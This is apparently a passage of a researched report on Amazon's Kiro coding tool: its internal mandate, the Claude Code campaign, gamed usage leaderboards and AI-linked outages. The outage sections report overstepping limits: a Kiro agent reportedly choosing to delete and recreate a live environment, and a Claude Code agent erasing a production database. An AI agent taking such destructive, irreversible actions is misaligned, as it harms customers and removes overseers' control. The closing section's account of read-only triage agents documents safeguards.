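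The memo that Reuters saw appeared on Amazon's internal news site in November, a week after Kiro became generally available. Two senior vice-presidents, Peter DeSantis at AWS and Dave Treadwell on the retail side, signed the memo, which made Kiro the "recommended AI-native development tool for Amazon". Engineers could keep using the tools that Amazon already supported, but the company didn't plan to support any more from other companies. DeSantis and Treadwell told the engineers that their feedback would help improve Amazon's products.

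Pushing its engineers to use Kiro helps Amazon find faults before customers do, but it also put the company in an awkward position. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, whose models run in Kiro, and had a $38 billion deal to supply OpenAI with computing. Reuters also noted that Amazon was fighting a reputation for trailing its rivals in AI tools.

### The campaign for Claude Code

By February 2026, about 1,500 employees had endorsed a call on an internal forum for Amazon to formally adopt Claude Code. Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report, adds that some of them had to sell Claude Code to customers through Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* quotes one employee who expected customers to ask why they should trust "a tool that we did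 not approve for internal use".

Amazon replied that it had not explicitly banned Claude Code, but had stricter requirements for production code, which goes into live products. In practice, teams needed formal approval to use Claude Code for that work. TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026) attributes the policy to the need to protect Amazon's code and its customers' data. The engineers objected that Amazon had imposed one broad restriction when it could have tailored controls to particular risks.

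Engineers could reasonably prefer Claude Code even though Kiro already used Claude models, because a coding agent also depends on the software around the model, which decides what the model sees and which tools it can use. On Slashdot, one reader saw little difference between the two products, and another answered that the value of Claude Code was in its plug-ins and in how far people could adapt it to their own way of working.

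Amazon gave way in May 2026, when Jim Haughwout, its vice-president for developer tools, told staff that they could now use Claude Code and that Codex would follow the next week. Both would run on Bedrock, which kept the work on Amazon's own cloud and presumably made the security objection easier to settle. Tangermann read the decision as something of an admission that Kiro wasn't good enough. Amazon said that no single tool suits all its teams, and that teams were still "primarily using" Kiro.

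### Usage figures, targets and rankings

Amazon had figures to support that reply. It said about 70% of its software engineers had used Kiro at least once in January 2026, and in May it put the share using Kiro at 83%. These figures show that Kiro was widely used at Amazon, but they are weak evidence that it was good. An engineer who opened Kiro once in January counts towards the 70% as much as one who used it all month. Kiro was also the recommended tool at the time, while Claude Code required approval for production work. Amazon gave the 83% figure as it was widening access, so it can't show what engineers chose once they could choose more freely.

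The 1,500 endorsements are skewed the other way, toward people who wanted Claude Code, because those content with Kiro had no reason to join the thread.

Amazon was also pressing its developers to use AI in general. It set a target for more than 80% of them to use AI every week and began tracking their token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which draws on the Financial Times. Employees described giving pointless jobs to MeshClaw, the internal project that became Kiro Crew, to raise their totals. Some of the internal users AWS counted when it launched Crew may therefore have been using it to climb the leaderboard.

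Another ranking, KiroRank, scored employees on their use of Kiro itself, and they could earn badges that appeared beside their names in the company directory. *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* reports that several employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough. Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026) adds that the complaint came up in a performance review. Amazon had assured staff that token counts played no part in those reviews, but employees told the Financial Times that managers looked at the counts.

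Amazon shut KiroRank down in late May, saying internally that the project had met its goal of making people aware of AI tools. Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." According to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, Treadwell thought the ranking was well meant but said it had raised costs, since Amazon pays for the computing used by pointless tasks.

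Amazon said publicly that a group of employees had built KiroRank, that it was never a "formal or approved tool", and that nobody had intended it to promote use for its own sake. The company also said that it measures tokens to understand costs, but doesn't require teams to use AI or track whether they do. Its claims about not requiring or tracking AI use are hard to reconcile with a weekly target, or with percentages that Amazon could only have obtained by counting users.

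Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, connects the episode with Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that people will naturally use more of a resource if their employer says this is how to succeed. But Luria also defended having some incentive, because most people won't change how they work without one. On that view, pushing employees to try Kiro could be sensible even though the resulting usage figures are weak evidence of its quality.

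Amazon has since switched to a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. In November 2026, Bishop reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that new guidelines for Amazon's software engineers put results for customers ahead of how much AI the engineers use. Kiro's own team also has reason to be careful about counting code, because one of its engineers may have 50 agents running at once and could produce a lot of code, none of it useful. Doerrfeld (2026) concludes in *One engineer, 50 agents*, based on an interview with Kiro's head of engineering, Kathy Kam, that people game counts of code, so it is better to track how often a team has to undo a release or repeat a prompt.

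## Did Kiro cause outages at Amazon?

Kiro probably made the change that caused one small AWS outage in December 2025. Amazon concedes that AI tools were involved but blames the engineer's access rights. Press reports have also linked AI tools to another AWS incident, which reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, and to failures on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. None of the main accounts of the shopping-site failures names Kiro as a cause.

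### What happened in December

The Financial Times broke the story on 20 February 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use in mid-December. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed.

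In cloud computing, an environment is the set of running resources a program depends on, such as servers, databases and network settings. Engineers often delete and rebuild a test environment because this can be quicker than finding the fault. Doing the same to a live environment can cut customers off until the rebuild finishes. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders therefore don't know what problem the engineers had given Kiro or why the recovery took so long.

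The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending and usage over time. The fault hit one of AWS's two regions in mainland China, out of 39 worldwide. In its published reply, Amazon said that its computing, storage, database and AI services were unaffected and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon called the event "brief" but didn't say how long it lasted. Thirteen hours isn't brief, but losing a cost report for that long is a minor problem if your website still works.

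For comparison, an AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon attributed that outage to a bug in its automation software.

The December story spread widely, but most of the coverage goes back to the same four people. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists five reports: three news articles based on the Financial Times, a blog post, and Amazon's reply. The entry's date, 15 December, is approximate. Some details changed in the retelling. According to the database entry, Kiro deleted "part of the working environment", while Futurism reported that an AI tool deleted the "entire coding environment". Futurism's version is hard to reconcile with the rest of the story, because deleting the environment where engineers write programs wouldn't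 normally interrupt a service for customers.

### Who chose to delete the environment?

The Financial Times' sources said that Kiro made the decision. Amazon replied that the engineer had been using a role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. The role had "broader permissions than expected", which Amazon said made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

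Amazon's answer explains how the deletion was possible, but not who decided on it. Amazon hasn't publicly said that the engineer made the decision, or denied that Kiro did. The only direct evidence about who decided comes from the newspaper's sources.

The engineer may still have approved the deletion. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before taking any action. If that default was on, someone approved the deletion, and "user error" fairly describes that part of the event. If someone had turned the prompts off, Kiro could have gone ahead without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was checking each step.

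The spokesperson's description of the default is roughly right, though too broad. According to its current documentation, Kiro asks about every file edit only in "supervised" mode, and the default mode is "autopilot". In both modes it asks before running a command it doesn't recognise, but users can add commands to a trusted list. In the terminal version, Kiro either asks each time it uses a tool or treats the tool as trusted, and users can make every tool trusted with a single instruction. Kiro should therefore ask before running a command to delete a live environment, unless the user has already waived that check. The settings may have been different in December 2025, and Amazon hasn't disclosed which ones the engineer used.

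### Which safeguard failed?

Amazon attributed the problem to permissions. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. AWS recommends a similar setup to customers. It explains in its instructions for connecting Kiro's terminal version to AWS through an AWS server that the connection uses the credentials on the engineer's computer, so Kiro can do only what the engineer is allowed to do.

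Using the engineer's permissions prevents the agent from gaining extra powers, but it also gives the agent any powers that the engineer doesn't need for the job or doesn't know about. If the engineer's role was too broad in December, so was Kiro's access. Both accounts can be partly true. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, as Amazon implies, and the decision to delete could still have been the agent's.

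The engineers also didn't need another person's approval before making the change, although AWS normally requires it, according to the Financial Times. Amazon afterwards introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand, and called the involvement of AI "a coincidence". An engineer with the same role could have typed the command to delete the environment, and the October outage shows that ordinary automation can do far more damage. But an engineer who knew that customers were using the service would probably have looked for a less drastic repair first.

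Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites an analysis of 470 proposed changes to open-source programs, in which AI-written code had about 1.7 times as many problems as human-written code. The analysis came from CodeRabbit, a code-review company with an interest in the result, and it measured faults in code rather than bad decisions about running systems.

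The new peer review is a better test of Amazon's explanation. If the broad role had been the whole problem, narrowing it would have been enough. Peer review protects against a bad decision by someone who has permission to carry it out, so by adding it, Amazon acted as though the decision had needed a check too. A reviewer can also stop a rash human, so the change isn't an admission that AI was at fault. Companies often add safeguards after human mistakes, though The Decoder found the late safeguards hard to reconcile with Amazon's talk of user error.

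Amazon hasn't explained why nobody had to approve the change, and the reason would settle the argument. If the broad role let its holder skip approval, a deletion by hand would also have gone through, and Amazon is right that the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence. If the engineers could skip approval because an AI tool was making the change, then the tool's involvement mattered.

A similar accident with a rival's tool partly supports Amazon. Nolan describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation mistook the live system for duplicates that were safe to delete and erased the real site, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and admitted that he had relied too much on the agent, which had both made the changes and carried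 them out. This kind of failure therefore isn't unique to Kiro. But Claude Code was also an agent that could delete things, and nobody was checking it, so the accident better supports the claim that this could happen with any agent than the claim that it could happen with any developer tool.

Peer review also has limits. The Stack noted that AWS didn't say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents. Review also depends on people reading what they approve, and one Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had come to depend on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". Amazon was pressing its developers to use AI every week. A Kiro spec wouldn't make up for these weaknesses, since it doesn't limit what an agent can delete.

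### The alleged second incident

Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times about another incident, involving Amazon Q Developer, the older assistant. The senior AWS employee counted "at least two production outages" and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Much less is public about this incident than about the one in December. The Financial Times' account, as others relay it, doesn't identify the affected system or give the length of the outage. The date is also uncertain. A Reuters report in The Standard puts both outages in December, while The Decoder says only that the Q Developer incident happened in "recent months".

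Amazon first said that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its published reply, it then called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if something broke in an internal system, or in a part of Amazon outside AWS. But readers could easily conclude from the second statement that nothing happened, although Amazon seems to have accepted in the first that something did. AWS also told The Decoder that it had added safeguards "following these events", in the plural, though this may just be loose wording.

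The disagreement may be about what counts as an outage. Engineers can call a failure a production outage when it stops an internal system that colleagues depend on, even if no customer notices. Whatever happened in the Q Developer case, it isn't evidence against Kiro. But if the employees were right, it suggests a wider weakness in how AWS supervised its agents, because the engineers in that case reportedly didn't need a second approval either.

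### The shopping-site failures of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The worst lasted about six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. More than 22,000 people reported problems on the tracking site Downdetector (Fortune, 2026). Amazon attributed the six-hour failure to a faulty code release, according to Tom's Hardware.

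Treadwell, the senior vice-president on the retail side, asked staff to attend a meeting about the failures on 10 March. The Financial Times saw a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of several factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) adds that the note also listed new uses of generative AI, because "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Roytburg reports that the reference to AI-assisted changes had disappeared from the document by the time of the meeting. Amazon may have removed it because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

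Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS. Amazon called the cause of even the one incident "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems had let a user's error spread too far.

As in December, Amazon blamed the missing safeguard and played down what had led to the mistake. An outage like this needs both, so "unrelated" is too strong. An important difference is that in March a person read the advice and acted on it. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the March failures as a lesson about agents, but that description better fits the reported events of December.

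Amazon's reply also covers only incidents from a single week, while the briefing note concerned a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon could be right that AI played a part in only one of that week's incidents and still have had a longer-running problem with AI-assisted changes.

Reports conflict about whether Amazon then added an approval rule for AI-assisted changes. Futurism, following the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve such changes. Tom's Hardware also reported an approval rule and attributed it to Treadwell. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools and said the Financial Times had already corrected some of its first claims.

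Treadwell did, however, write about adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site. Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*, a second-hand account of Business Insider's reporting, describes a temporary policy for about 335 critical systems. Perhaps Amazon tightened the checks on all changes to those systems, whether or not AI had helped. That would be consistent with the exact wording of Amazon's denial, but not with the rule that the Financial Times reported.

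Amazon's statement refers only to "an AI tool". Legal Insurrection links one of the outages to Amazon Q, again secondhand. Kiro appears in the March coverage mainly as background. For example, Nolan's article mentions the December report right after the shopping-site failures.

### How the Kiro team limits its own agent

By August 2026, Kiro's own engineers were using an agent to investigate faults in live systems. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team behind Kiro's model service does this. When an alarm goes off, the monitoring system opens a ticket and a small program starts a session of Kiro's terminal version to deal with it. The agent searches the logs, tests possible explanations and posts a diagnosis that links each claim to the query behind it.

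At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm showed that a model's answers were stalling partway through. Less than 14 minutes later, the ticket had a diagnosis and a recommended next step. The on-call engineer read it and decided what to do.

The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, so it can inspect a server but not delete one. This restriction works even if the model ignores an instruction in its prompt or a tired person approves a request without reading it. With this kind of access, Kiro couldn't have carried out the December deletion, even if the engineer had agreed to it.

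The restriction has little effect on this job because 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, and the team can put controls on the rest. The agent can still do difficult work. In another case, an alarm seemed to show that a whole model was short of capacity. The agent matched each error to the servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers, which led the team to a hidden bug in another system. These examples come from the team itself. They also involve finding faults, whereas fixing them usually requires permission to change things.

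Read-only access also can't stop the agent from giving bad advice, which Amazon said was the problem in March. The triage agent relies on the same sort of material, including old instructions, wikis and notes on past incidents. When a document leads it to a wrong answer, the agent corrects the document. Engineers review the new playbooks it drafts. For ambiguous questions, it consults models from three providers and looks for more evidence if their answers differ. Engineers' corrections go into every later session, so a bad one could do lasting harm. Somarouthu admits that the system that records these corrections once accepted whatever text was waiting.

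AWS encourages customers to give agents more freedom than Kiro's team gives its own triage agent. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) lists software migrations and incident investigation among the jobs that Crew can continue without active supervision. On its developer blog, AWS promotes using its DevOps Agent to find the cause of an incident and Kiro's terminal version to help turn the findings into deployed fixes, "without manual toil". Deploying a fix requires the kind of access that the triage agent is denied. Customers who allow it will depend much more on roles with narrow permissions and on a second person's approval, the two protections that were missing in December.

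Kiro was among the services affected by AWS connectivity problems in Northern Virginia on 15 November 2026, according to outages.live's *AWS* (2026), and there is no sign that it caused them. No later outage blamed on Kiro seems to have become public. This is only mildly reassuring, because AWS publishes roughly one full post-mortem a year, by The Stack's count, and the December incident took two months to reach the press.
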